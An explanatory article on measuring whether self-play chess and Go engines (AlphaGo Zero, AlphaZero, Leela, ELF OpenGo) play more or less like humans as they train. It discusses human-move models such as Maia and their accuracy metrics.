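# Measuring how humanlike chess and Go engines are as they train by self-play

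## Self-play engines and what "humanlike" can mean

A chess or Go engine is a program that reads a position and picks a move. Engines have surpassed the best human players. Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. Both programs relied on human knowledge. Deep Blue judged positions by features that grandmasters had helped to write, and AlphaGo's network first learned to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games or grandmaster-designed features. It started from random play and learned from games against itself, a method called self-play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the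 version that had beaten Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

AlphaGo Zero's training process saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps. Researchers can order such checkpoints from weakest to strongest and compare each with what people do in the same positions. This shows whether an engine that has never seen a human game plays more or less like a person as it improves.

### Why chess and Go

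McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, list three requirements for this kind of study. Machines must already play better than people, so that their own weakness does not limit the comparison. There must be a large number of recorded human decisions, each with its context, and the people who made them must range widely in skill.

Chess has both superhuman programs and extensive records of human play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg date the arrival of definitively superhuman chess programs to 2005 at the latest. Lichess, a free online platform, had recorded more than a billion games by 2020 and was adding over a million a day, with the position, the move and the time on the clock for every decision. Go has large archives too. Silver and colleagues drew on amateur games from the KGS server and professional games from the GoKifu collection. They used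 the professional games to plot how often AlphaGo Zero's network predicted a professional's move as training went on.

A rating, such as Elo, expresses playing strength through expected results. The chance that player A beats player B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win about three games in four. The formula depends only on the difference between ratings, so ratings from separate pools of players are not directly comparable. Silver and colleagues had to include AlphaGo's matches against Lee Sedol and the European champion Fan Hui in their calculation, because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo were unrealistically high. On Lichess, the mean rating in 2020 was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

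### Three ways to build an engine

Until 2020, the standard example of a classical engine was Stockfish, an open-source chess program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version. It scored a position by adding up weighted features defined by experts, such as the value of the pieces, their mobility, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. It then looked ahead through continuations, assuming best play on both sides and skipping any line it could prove irrelevant. It searched about 70 million positions a second.

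Stockfish now evaluates positions differently than it did in early 2020. In August of that year, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced an alternative to the expert-written scoring: a small neural network that had learned from the engine's own evaluations of millions of positions and gained more than 80 Elo in the developers' tests. According to Stockfish's release notes, the developers removed the hand-written part entirely in version 16.1, and for version 19, released in 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a strong network from Leela, a self-play engine. A result about "Stockfish" therefore means little without a year, and the 2020 findings concern the engine with human concepts written into it.

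Self-play engines replace the hand-written score with a learned one. AlphaGo Zero uses one neural network with two outputs: a policy, which gives each legal move a probability from the position alone, and a value, which estimates who will win. The original AlphaGo used separate policy and value networks. The engine combines both outputs with tree search, looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go. It searched only about 80,000 chess positions a second, yet it beat Stockfish in a 100-game match in 2017 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, although some people later disputed the conditions. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, and KataGo is a Go engine that trains in much the same way.

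A third type of program, the human-move model, learns from human games to predict the move a person would play rather than the best one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built one, Maia, by training a network with AlphaZero's design on Lichess games. They used its policy network without tree search, because looking ahead made the predictions worse. The approach has since spread. *Otter* (2026) reports that a successor, Maia-2, was trained on 9.1 billion positions from 169 million games, and *Matilda* (2026) describes a network from the KataGo project that predicts human Go moves for a chosen strength and era.

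### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero's training repeats a short cycle.

1. The program sets the network's parameters, written θ, to random values. Its first games are close to noise.
2. In each position it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulated lines of play, which the current network guides. The search returns a probability π for each move, in proportion to how often the simulations tried that move.
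3. The program picks its move from π and goes on until the game ends. The rules then settle the winner, z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
4. Training adjusts θ so that the policy network's probabilities, p, come closer to π, and the value network's estimate, v, comes closer to z.
5. The improved network guides the next round of games.

Most of the learning depends on the search. At each branch a simulation takes the move with the highest sum Q + U, where Q is the average value found so far below that move and

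U = c_puct · P · √(total visits at this position) / (1 + visits to this move).

P is the policy network's probability for the move, and c_puct is a constant that sets how much to explore. The search explores a move early if the policy network rates it highly, but as the move's visits increase, U shrinks and the choice depends mainly on Q. The search can therefore reject a move that the policy network favours if it turns out badly a few moves later. In the final, larger version of AlphaGo Zero, the policy network alone had a rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the same network with search. Training brings the policy network closer to the play of the network with search, and a better policy network makes the next search stronger.

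The loss function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, puts both aims in one line:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the value network's forecast of the winner. If the network gives v = 0.6 to a player who then loses, the term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, whereas a forecast of −0.6 would have given 0.16. The second term is the cross-entropy between the search's move probabilities and the policy network's. If the search puts 70% on one move and 30% on another, the cross-entropy is about 0.61 (the lowest possible here) for a policy network with the same split, and about 1.19 for one with 20% and 80%. The last term, scaled by a small constant c (0.0001), keeps the parameters from growing large, which guards against memorising the training games.

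The program mixes random noise into the policy network's probabilities at the start of each search so that even unlikely moves get tried. A new AlphaGo Zero checkpoint took over generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the best checkpoint so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest parameters. It also counted a draw as 0 and had the value network predict the expected result.

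### Where people can enter the loop

In the loss, the target π comes from the search and the target z comes from the rules of the game, while the third term depends only on the size of the parameters. The loss therefore neither rewards nor penalizes a checkpoint for choosing the same move as a human.

People still shape the process. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero receives: the rules, a scoring method, an input laid out like the board, and the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. They chose the network design from work on image recognition and tuned the search settings for strength. None of this specifies which moves are good. They also let the program fill its own eyes (enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive), which every earlier program had ruled out.

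Other engines use more human knowledge. AlphaGo Master ran the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from a network trained on human games. KataGo receives hand-made inputs, including a map of the stones that a ladder (a zigzag capturing sequence) could capture, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Its network also learns to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board, an addition from *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). Those predictions are specific to Go but don't use human moves.

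Human influence can also enter more subtly, through starting positions. *Experimental Neural Nets* reports that 5 to 10% of the data for some KataGo networks was human or other external data, used as opening positions for self-play games or as "hints" that make the search look harder at a surprising move. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains that in a run on one difficult Go problem, KataGo got human solution attempts only as starting boards, and never the move that people believed best. From December 2022, KataGo's main run also included hand-written positions meant to fix a known weakness. The engine still chooses the moves in such games, but people have decided which parts of the game it practises. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are therefore cleaner evidence of what learning from results does by itself than a recent KataGo network is.

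### Four meanings of "humanlike"

People have called AlphaZero humanlike for different reasons. Its makers thought its search was arguably closer to human thinking because it looks at few positions and chooses them well, while many chess commentators were referring to its dynamic style. At least four more definite claims are easier to test than either of these.

An engine can be humanlike by choosing the same moves as people. The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from human games in which the engine's first choice is the move the human played. The Maia network trained on players rated around 1900 reached 52.9% on players at that level. No single engine could come near 100% at every level, because players of different strength choose different moves in the same position.

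A humanlike engine can also make the same mistakes as people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Maia predicted human blunders better than any version of Leela they tested, at almost every size of error. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a different kind of mistake, made by a KataGo network from December 2023. The attacker sets up a particular capturing situation, and KataGo gives up two stones for no reason the researchers could identify. The paper reports that the attack succeeded in 91% of games, even with KataGo searching 512 positions per move.

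An engine can be humanlike by representing human concepts internally. A human concept here is a notion that players use, such as material or king safety, defined precisely enough to compute for any position. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found features inside chess networks that correspond to forks and pins, tactics familiar to club players, along with features for lesser-known patterns.

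An engine can also be humanlike by learning things in the same order as people. Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero focused on greedily capturing stones, much like a beginner. By 19 hours it was playing for influence and territory and handling the life and death of groups. But it understood ladders only much later, while people learn them near the start.

### Why equal strength settles none of them

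A rating depends only on a player's results. Making a world-class engine throw away its queen at random in a certain share of its games could bring its rating down to 1500. Its results would then match those of an average Lichess player, but most of its moves would be far better than that player's and its errors far stranger.

Real engines show the same gap between strength and resemblance to human play. Stockfish is commonly weakened for human opponents by limiting how far ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions, with depth limits from 1 to 15, on human moves from nine rating bands between 1100 and 1900. The versions matched between 33% and 41% of the moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, so the weakened versions were not playing like weak people. The strongest version was the best predictor even for fairly weak players. Depths 11, 13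 and 15 scored almost the same, although they differ considerably in strength.

The same experiment shows that building human concepts into an engine does not necessarily make its moves more humanlike. The version of Stockfish it tested had king safety and pawn structure written into its evaluation, whereas Leela had to find whatever concepts it uses by itself. Leela's strongest version still matched more human moves, at best 46% against Stockfish's 41%. A depth-limited Stockfish also has no order of learning to compare with a student's, because it gets stronger only when someone raises its search depth.

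### The question

The measurements are meant to show whether a system that learns only from results becomes less humanlike in how it solves problems. There are decent reasons to expect either outcome.

Self-play can lead an engine to humanlike moves because the same moves are good for humans and engines, and centuries of human play have presumably found many of them. AlphaZero discovered each of the 12 most common human chess openings and played it often during training, without being shown any of them. But nothing in the loss keeps an engine close to human play once it finds something that wins more. AlphaGo Zero found standard human corner sequences and later preferred new variations on them. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but lost to it, which led the researchers to suggest that AlphaGo Zero might be learning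 a strategy different in kind from human play.

A checkpoint that matches human moves less often has not necessarily drifted away from human play. If it stops agreeing with a 1500-rated player, it may only have stopped making that player's errors, which a grandmaster would also avoid. To show drift, its agreement with strong players would have to fall as well, and in positions where the human move was good. A surprising move doesn't prove much about self-play either. AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, and it had begun its training on human games.

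## Choosing human games and a model of human moves to measure against

Whether a checkpoint has drifted away from human play depends on which humans it is compared with. The comparison needs recorded games and usually a model of human moves as well. As McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg point out, most chess positions occur only once, so the record of most positions holds one person's move. If a player rated 1500 castled and the engine would push a pawn, the record doesn't show whether the pawn move would be ordinary or bizarre for a player at that level. A model trained on millions of games by similar players can estimate that.

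### Whose games, at what speed, from which years

Skill is the first thing to consider when choosing games, because players at different levels choose different moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted Lichess games into bins 100 rating points wide, kept only games in which both players fell into the same bin, and made a separate test set for each of the nine bins from 1100 to 1900. A single pooled test set would have hidden any change in accuracy with skill and given most weight to the middle of the scale, where most online games take place. Training data has the same imbalance. Monroe and colleagues corrected for it by dividing the scale into 22 bins and drawing up to ten games for each bin from every block of 20,000.

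Lichess gives each player a separate rating for each speed of game, so ratings from different formats aren't comparable. Blitz allows each player 3 to 8 minutes for the whole game, and Rapid allows 8 to 15. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg excluded the two fastest formats, which allow a minute or less, because players there often care more about the clock than about the moves. Among later models, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) used Rapid in *Maia-2*, while Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) used Blitz in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, as did Monroe and colleagues. The choice matters because tests in *Matilda* show that a model trained on Blitz predicts Rapid moves less well.

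All of these are fast games. Zhang and colleagues note that people make most Blitz moves in under five seconds, and that slower games are too scarce online to train on in the same way. An engine may therefore disagree with the model of human moves by choosing a move that the same players would have found with ten more minutes.

The years the games come from matter for two reasons. First, test games have to be separate from training games, so McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reserved December 2019 for testing. Tang and colleagues then trained on games from 2013 to 2023 but left out that month so they could test on the same games. Second, people now study with engines, and strong Go players have done so since AlphaGo. If a self-play engine agrees with professional games from 2025, part of the agreement may come from people copying engines.

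Some of the supposedly human players may also be engines. Lichess hosts declared bot accounts and flags accounts that break its terms of service. In the *Matilda* audit, these two groups supplied 12 to 42% of the unfiltered data at ratings of 2800 to 2900, 59 to 77% at 2900 to 3000, and 76 to 98% above 3000. Almost none of the club-level data came from them. This fits McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's view that the database consists almost entirely of genuine human games, since their bins stop at 1900. But anyone comparing an engine with the very best online players has to check the accounts first, or the engine could look humanlike because it is being compared with other engines.

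### Which positions to leave out

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg dropped the first 10 ply (five moves by each side) of every game, because players often know these moves by heart and a model can score well on them by memorising popular openings. They also dropped moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock, when players may move almost at random. They drew 10,000 games for each rating bin, which left about 500,000 positions per test set.

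Leaving out the opening makes a test less useful for studying self-play. AlphaZero found the most common human openings without seeing them, and most of that achievement is in the first few moves, which the test doesn't score.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same two filters to Blitz games from 2022 and got 884,049 test positions, which Monroe and colleagues later reused. Monroe and colleagues say the filters cut the first ten moves and Zhang and colleagues say the first five, but both probably mean the first 10 ply. *Matilda* instead keeps nearly the whole game. On its test set of players rated above 2500, a mid-sized Maia-3 model picks the human move 62.0% of the time, which isn't comparable with scores on the filtered sets.

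A subtler problem is that a player who always answers an opening the same way can appear in both the training and the test data with an identical position and move. In *Matilda*, this was true of 10.8% of the test positions, and of 23% for players above 3000. Removing these positions barely changed the results, with the model's improvement over Maia-3 for players above 3000 falling from 21.9% to 20.9%. The check is easy to run, and a model that had memorised more could lose more of its improvement.

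### Maia and its nine peaks

Maia is a set of nine models, one for each rating bin from 1100 to 1900. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained each on 12 million games from its own bin, taking 20 blocks of 200,000 games from each of 2017, 2018 and 2019. (Another passage in their supplement gives the starting date as January 2016.) The input was the current position and the previous 12 ply, and adding that history raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. They used a small network because they judged that the slight improvement from a much larger one wasn't worth the extra computation.

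The lowest score for any model on any of the nine test sets was 46%, when the model trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. The highest was 52.9%. Each model did best near the rating it had trained on, and its accuracy fell away smoothly on either side. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg list the peaks for five of the nine:

| Model trained on players rated | Predicts best the players rated | Accuracy there |
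|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Most of the peaks are slightly above the training rating. One plausible reason is that good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also found. Stronger players make more good moves, which would shift every peak towards higher ratings.

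The peak in a model's accuracy across player ratings matters as much as its average accuracy. A model could score 50% at every rating by learning only the moves that everybody makes, such as recapturing after the opponent takes a piece. It would be fairly accurate but useless for telling whether a move is typical of a beginner or of a strong club player. One version of Leela had this flat profile, with 40% accuracy for players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900.

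Peaks also help to tell drift from improvement. A checkpoint that agrees less with the 1100 model but more with the 1900 model has probably just got better at chess. If its agreement falls with all nine models, it may have drifted or become stronger than the scale covers, and telling which would require a model of stronger players.

The nine models also often choose the same move. The model trained on players rated 1100 matches the one trained on 1900 players in 65% of positions, and the one trained on 1300 players in 79%. Only about a third of positions can therefore help distinguish the two ends of the scale, which is one reason test sets need to be large.

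### From nine models to one

The nine Maia models were trained separately, so their predictions for different ratings need not be consistent. For the same position, they may predict that 1300-rated players will find the right move, 1400-rated players will blunder, and 1500-rated players will find the right move, even though people rarely improve that way.

Maia-2 replaces the nine Maia models with one network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. To measure what they call coherence, Tang and colleagues counted the positions a model treats monotonically, meaning that the probability it gives to the correct move rises at every step up the rating scale. The original models did this in about 1% of positions and Maia-2 in 27%. Tang and colleagues also counted positions where a model predicts a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. The original models did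 this in 17% of positions and Maia-2 in 22%. Maia-2 was not required to be monotonic, since real players at different levels may differ in other ways.

Coherence makes it possible to compare skill levels by varying the rating input. Changing the player's own rating while holding the opponent's fixed changed Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions. Changing only the opponent's rating changed it in up to 6%. If an engine's moves look more like those of a 1800-rated player than a 1500-rated player, the difference is more likely to come from skill when the model is coherent, because separately trained networks also vary at random.

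Maia-2's gain in accuracy was smaller than the headline figure. Tang and colleagues averaged accuracy over three groups of players, rated up to 1600, between 1600 and 2000, and above 2000. Maia-2 scored 53.25%, against 51.39% for the best single Maia model. But that baseline uses one Maia model for everybody, which is not how Maia was meant to be used. Choosing the best of the three Maia models they list for each group gives 52.43%, which reduces Maia-2's lead to about 0.8 points.

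Zhang and colleagues built ALLIE, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that predicts the next chess move from all the moves so far, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its training started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and used 91 million Blitz games, balanced by rating. Without search, it chose the human move in 55.7% of the test positions. It also predicts how long a person will think, with a correlation of 0.70 with actual thinking times, and when a person will resign. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human did, and in 0.1% of the others. A strict definition of "humanlike" would include thinking time and resignation, which move-matching accuracy doesn't measure.

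Maia-3, from Monroe and colleagues in May 2026, is the most accurate of these models on the ALLIE test set, at 57.1%. It trained on Blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025. Like the systems above, it takes the players' ratings as inputs, but it represents the board as 64 squares and learns how squares relate to one another through the movement of the pieces. Monroe and colleagues compared the models on the same 884,049 positions, with a margin of error of 0.1 points on each figure:

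| Model | Accuracy | Parameters | Sees earlier moves | Uses search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 57.1% | 79 million | yes | no |
| Maia-3, medium | 56.6% | 23 million | yes | no |
| Maia-3, small | 55.4% | 5 million | yes | no |
| ALLIE with search | 55.9% | 355 million | yes | yes |
| ALLIE without search | 55.7% | 355 million | yes | no |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion | yes | no |
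| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | no | no |
| Maia, nearest rating | 51.6% | 92 million | no | no |

GPT-3.5 is a general language model from OpenAI that is not known to have been trained specifically for chess. Given the game so far as text, it predicted human moves better than Maia and Maia-2.

The lower rows probably understate the older models' accuracy. The table lists Maia as seeing no earlier moves, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave it the last 12 ply and found that this raised accuracy by about 3 points. If the comparison left out those moves, that may explain much of the gap between Maia and ALLIE. The comparison also used the top Maia model for every player above 1900. Maia-2 was trained on Rapid games, but the test set is Blitz.

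A model can predict human moves more accurately when it sees earlier positions as well as the current one. Monroe and colleagues tested this with their small model, which was 54.0% accurate with only the current position and 55.4% accurate with seven earlier positions as well. Going back 31 positions gave no further improvement. The earlier moves may show what a player is planning, or how good the player is on the day. Tang and colleagues left earlier positions out of Maia-2 because the current position contains, in theory, everything a player needs, and they thought the earlier ones had little effect on people.

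### A human model for Go

For Go, the nearest equivalent is the human-imitation network that KataGo's developers added to the engine in 2024. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* describes it as trained on many human games to predict moves by players of different ranks and periods. Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan. A user can ask for the moves of a player at a chosen rank or, according to the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, of professionals from a chosen year as far back as 1800.

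The release notes illustrate the effect of rank with example positions, using predictions from a partly trained version of the network. For 20-kyu players, the most likely move follows the opponent's last stone. At 1 dan, the likely moves show some sense of good local shape. At 9 dan, the network's first choice strikes a specific weak point, and KataGo's own analysis confirms that this is among the best moves on the board. The notes don't give the network's accuracy by rank, so a researcher would have to test how reliable it is before measuring engines against it.

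The period setting is particularly useful for studying self-play because a researcher can ask what a professional would have played in 2015, before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, and get a human comparison that modern engines have not influenced. The developers expect the network to be less accurate for high-dan players, because it predicts from the position alone. They compare its output to a strong player's "first instinct with no reading" ("reading" is the Go term for working out sequences in one's head), whereas high-dan players do read. The Go experiments in *Matilda* support this expectation, since adding evidence from an engine's search improved predictions by about 2% for professionals and hardly at all for amateurs.

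### Why no model comes near 100%

Imagine a position that many players rated 1500 might face. Of these players, 45% would castle, 40% would push a pawn and 15% would capture a knight. A model that knew these shares exactly could do no better than predict castling every time, and it would be right 45% of the time. In general, if p(m | s, r) is the share of players with rating r who would choose move m in position s, then

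highest possible accuracy = the average over positions of max over m of p(m | s, r).

This ceiling is 100% only if everyone at a given rating always plays the same move in the same position. Some positions come close to this, such as those where only one move avoids losing a piece. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every model became more accurate as the gap between the best and second-best moves grew. But many positions have several reasonable moves, and the same person may choose differently on another day.

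Researchers have to estimate the ceiling indirectly for ordinary positions, because almost all of them occur only once. Most positions that recur frequently are from the opening or the end of the game.

One way to judge a model's accuracy at predicting human moves is to have a strong human do the same task. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network on positions from the KGS server, giving it the rank of the player to move. It correctly predicted the next move in 55.2% of 2 million test positions from games it had not seen. They reported that this matched the accuracy of a 6-dan player, a strong amateur.

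The human figure is much weaker evidence than the network's. The player, one of the researchers, guessed the moves in positions drawn at random from the test set and got 52% right, with a margin of ±5.8 points. The results section doesn't give the number of positions. If the margin is one standard error, he saw about 74, since √(0.52 × 0.48 / 74) ≈ 0.058, and his true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 64%. If it is a 95% interval, he saw about 285. The abstract calls the games professional, but the data section describes KGS players of varying rank. The experiment shows that one strong player failed to name the next move about half the time. It doesn't show that 55% is the limit for people or networks.

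Another way is to see what makes the models better. Monroe and colleagues suggest that accuracy is levelling off at around 50% at low and intermediate ratings because weaker play is simple to model but inconsistent. They suggest that strong players are more consistent, but that their reasons are harder for a network to learn. Two of their findings fit this account. Making the model bigger helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones, and adding earlier moves helped most with weak players, possibly because those moves reveal something about the individual. Zhang and colleagues found that doubling the size of their model had only a small effect on its predictions.

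Some of the remaining error comes from treating everyone with the same rating as the same person, rather than from chance. *Matilda* cites earlier work in which Maia, after further training on one person's games, matched that person's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more often if they had played at least 5,000 games. For players rated above 3000, for whom the population model has little data, adding an engine's analysis raised accuracy in Blitz from 60.1% to 66.1%. The highest achievable accuracy therefore depends on the information a model has about the player as well as the position. Maia-3's score of 57% should be compared with that limit, which is well below 100%, though nobody knows it exactly.

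If an engine picks the human move 45% of the time, the other 55% includes positions where other humans would also have chosen a different move. A better reference point than 100% is the score of a good human-move model on the same positions.

### Top choices and probabilities

Move-matching accuracy depends only on a model's first choice. Another measure uses the likelihood, which is the probability the model gave to the move the human played. This is usually summarized by averaging the negative logarithm, −ln p, over all positions. Lower is better, and a confident wrong prediction raises the average sharply. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves.

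Here are three models in the invented position, where 45% of players castle, 40% push the pawn and 15% take the knight:

| Model | Castle | Push pawn | Take knight | Top-choice accuracy | Average −ln p | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46% | 39% | 15% | 45% | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| B | 90% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 1.70 | 5.4 |
| C | 40% | 45% | 15% | 40% | 1.02 | 2.8 |

Models A and B have the same accuracy because both rank castling first. But B gives a very low probability to the pawn push, which two in five players would choose. Model C has the lowest accuracy, but its probabilities match the players' choices almost as well as A's do, because it only swaps the order of two nearly equally popular moves.

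In real tests too, a model's perplexity can improve with little gain in accuracy. For players above 2000, Maia-2 was less than one percentage point more accurate than the best of the original Maia models. On a separate test set, its perplexity for such players was 4.02, against 4.86 for the same Maia model. Most of the improvement was in how it spread probability across the plausible moves. There is room for this kind of improvement because the move a human plays is often among a model's likely moves without being its first choice. The network of Maddison and colleagues ranked the human move first 55% of the time and among its ten most likely moves 94% of the time.

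Accuracy has practical advantages over likelihood for studying self-play engines. It needs only the engine's chosen move, so it works for any engine, with or without search. Likelihood needs a probability for every move, and a self-play policy network learns its probabilities from search, which doesn't train it to predict human errors. If the network gives a probability of 0.1% to a blunder that a person played, the negative log-likelihood for that position is 6.9, and a modest number of blunders can dominate the average. A poor likelihood could then mean only that the engine gives human blunders very low probabilities.

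Probabilities are more useful in the other direction, when a researcher looks up the probability that a human-move model gives to an engine's move. In the invented position, an engine that pushes the pawn fails to match the 45% of players who castle, but Model A gives the pawn push 39%, so it is an ordinary human move. Another engine might choose a fourth move that A gives 0.1%. Accuracy would count both engines as wrong whenever the recorded player castled, while the probabilities separate an ordinary human alternative from a move that hardly any person would play. However, very small probabilities are the hardest to check. Telling 0.1% from 0.5% takes thousands of comparable positions, and the model has few examples to learn from in the unusual positions where an engine is most likely to surprise people.

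## Scoring a self-play engine's moves against human moves as it trains

Once a researcher has chosen the human games and a human-move model, the measurement itself takes five steps.

1. Take checkpoints from one training run, spaced closely at the start, where agreement with people tends to change fastest.
2. Give every checkpoint the same positions from human games and record its first choice in each.
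3. Work out its move-matching accuracy, or match rate for short.
4. Measure its strength in games against opponents that stay the same throughout the run, and plot strength and match rate against the same training time.
5. Score the human-move model on the same positions and draw its match rate as a horizontal line. This line stands in for the unknown highest achievable match rate.

The second step doesn't specify whether a checkpoint chooses moves with its network alone or with tree search. Silver and colleagues scored AlphaGo Zero's network alone against human moves but measured its strength with search. Search adds more than 2,000 rating points to the final version, so their plots show the network's score beside the rating of a much stronger player.

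The fourth step is easy to get wrong. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source version of AlphaZero for Go, built at Facebook AI Research. The researchers rated its checkpoints in two ways. When they compared each checkpoint only with the one before it, the ratings climbed mostly steadily, and climbed more when the checkpoints were closer together. When they had all the checkpoints play each other in a tournament, the results showed the network getting weaker between minibatches 300,000 and 400,000. (A minibatch is a small set of training positions, here 2,048, used for one update of the network.) If the match rate had fallen in that stretch, the first method would have made it look as if the network was improving by moving away from human play, when it was getting worse.

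Sampling error matters less because each Maia test set has about 500,000 positions. If positions were independent, a match rate near 50% would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500,000), or 0.07 percentage points. The uncertainty is larger because moves from the same game are correlated, a problem that *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) notes in its own statistics. Resampling whole games instead of single positions would account for this correlation.

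### AlphaGo Zero

For comparison with AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on the amateur KGS games and scored both on the professional GoKifu games. They give these match rates for the end of training:

| Network | Learned from | Amateur games (KGS) | Professional games (GoKifu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | KGS games, 3 days | 60.4% | 54.3% |
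| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | self-play, 3 days | not given | 49.0% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | self-play, 40 days | not given | 51.3% |

A block is a group of layers, so the 40-block network is about twice as deep as the others. The smaller AlphaGo Zero network matched professionals' moves 5.3 percentage points less often than the network trained on human games did. But with search, it beat the human-trained player within 24 hours of training.

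The longer run played 29 million games, against 4.9 million for the shorter one, and its match rate was 2.3 points higher. It also used a deeper network, which may account for some or all of the gain. Still, AlphaGo Zero was no further from professional play after the 40-day run than after the three-day run.

AlphaGo Zero's network also predicted the winners of the professional games better than the human-trained network did, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207, where 0 is perfect. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the paper's table of errors supports this result.) Since AlphaGo Zero judged these positions well, it probably missed human moves because it preferred other moves, not because the positions were unfamiliar.

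A second experiment by Silver and colleagues shows more directly that a stronger network can match human moves less often. They trained four network designs on the same 2 million self-play games and scored each on the GoKifu moves. Replacing AlphaGo's older type of layer with a newer one raised the match rate and added more than 600 Elo. Merging the policy and value networks into one lowered the match rate slightly but added about 600 Elo.

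The original AlphaGo, which began by learning from human games, played better as it got better at predicting human moves. Silver (2016) reports that its network predicted 57.0% of expert moves, compared with 44.4% for other groups' best result, and that small gains in accuracy brought large gains in strength. A network learning from good human players can get stronger by matching their moves more often, but a self-play network can get stronger without doing so.

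### ELF OpenGo

Tian and colleagues trained their main network for 1.5 million minibatches, about 20 million self-play games. They compared its predicted moves with those in 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015, chosen at random from the GoGoD database. These games predate AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, so the professionals could not have been copying AlphaGo.

The match rate with professionals' moves reached about 46% by minibatch 125,000, one-twelfth of the way through the run, and stayed there while the network kept getting stronger. Tian and colleagues measured strength against a fixed opponent, an earlier prototype of ELF OpenGo that had beaten four of the world's top 30 professionals by 20 games to 0. The new network became as strong as the prototype after roughly 1 million minibatches and won 60% of games against it by the end. Tian and colleagues concluded that the later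 gains in strength may not have come from predicting professionals' moves better.

The line may be flat because the network settled on its moves in most human positions early and improved in the rest, or because it began matching human moves in some positions and stopped matching them in others. An average over all positions doesn't show which happened. Tian and colleagues also don't report how a human-trained network scores on the same 1,000 games, so it isn't clear how far 46% is from the highest achievable rate.

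Other open projects could provide more curves. Minigo, an independent reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, has a script for checking a network against a set of professional games. Its README has instructions for running the script but no results. A researcher could draw the curve by running the script on the saved networks the project published. According to *Minigo* (2019), the program could play evenly against ELF OpenGo after ten days of training on 800 of Google's TPU chips.

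*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes a more recent program, QZero, which started from random moves and trained for about five months. Its developers tracked its progress with a curve of score gain and then tested it against people online. These tests measure QZero's strength, but not whether its moves became more or less humanlike during training.

### Leela beside Stockfish

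McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg ran eight versions of Leela on their nine Lichess test sets. All eight came from Leela's fifth generation of networks, and the weakest was not far from random play. Leela's developers rate the versions on an internal scale that isn't comparable with Lichess ratings. For five versions, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg list the best match rate and the players on whom the version reached it:

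| Leela version (internal rating) | Best match rate | Players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 26.3% | rated 1100 |
| 1600 | 31.4% | rated 1100 |
| 2200 | 37.1% | rated 1100 |
| 2700 | 40.2% | rated 1400 |
| 3200 | 46.0% | rated 1900 |

Each figure is a version's best score across the nine test sets, so the column mixes results on players of different strength. On players rated 1900, the weaker versions scored no higher than the table shows. The rise on that group, from at most 26.3% to 46.0%, is therefore at least as large as the rise in the table.

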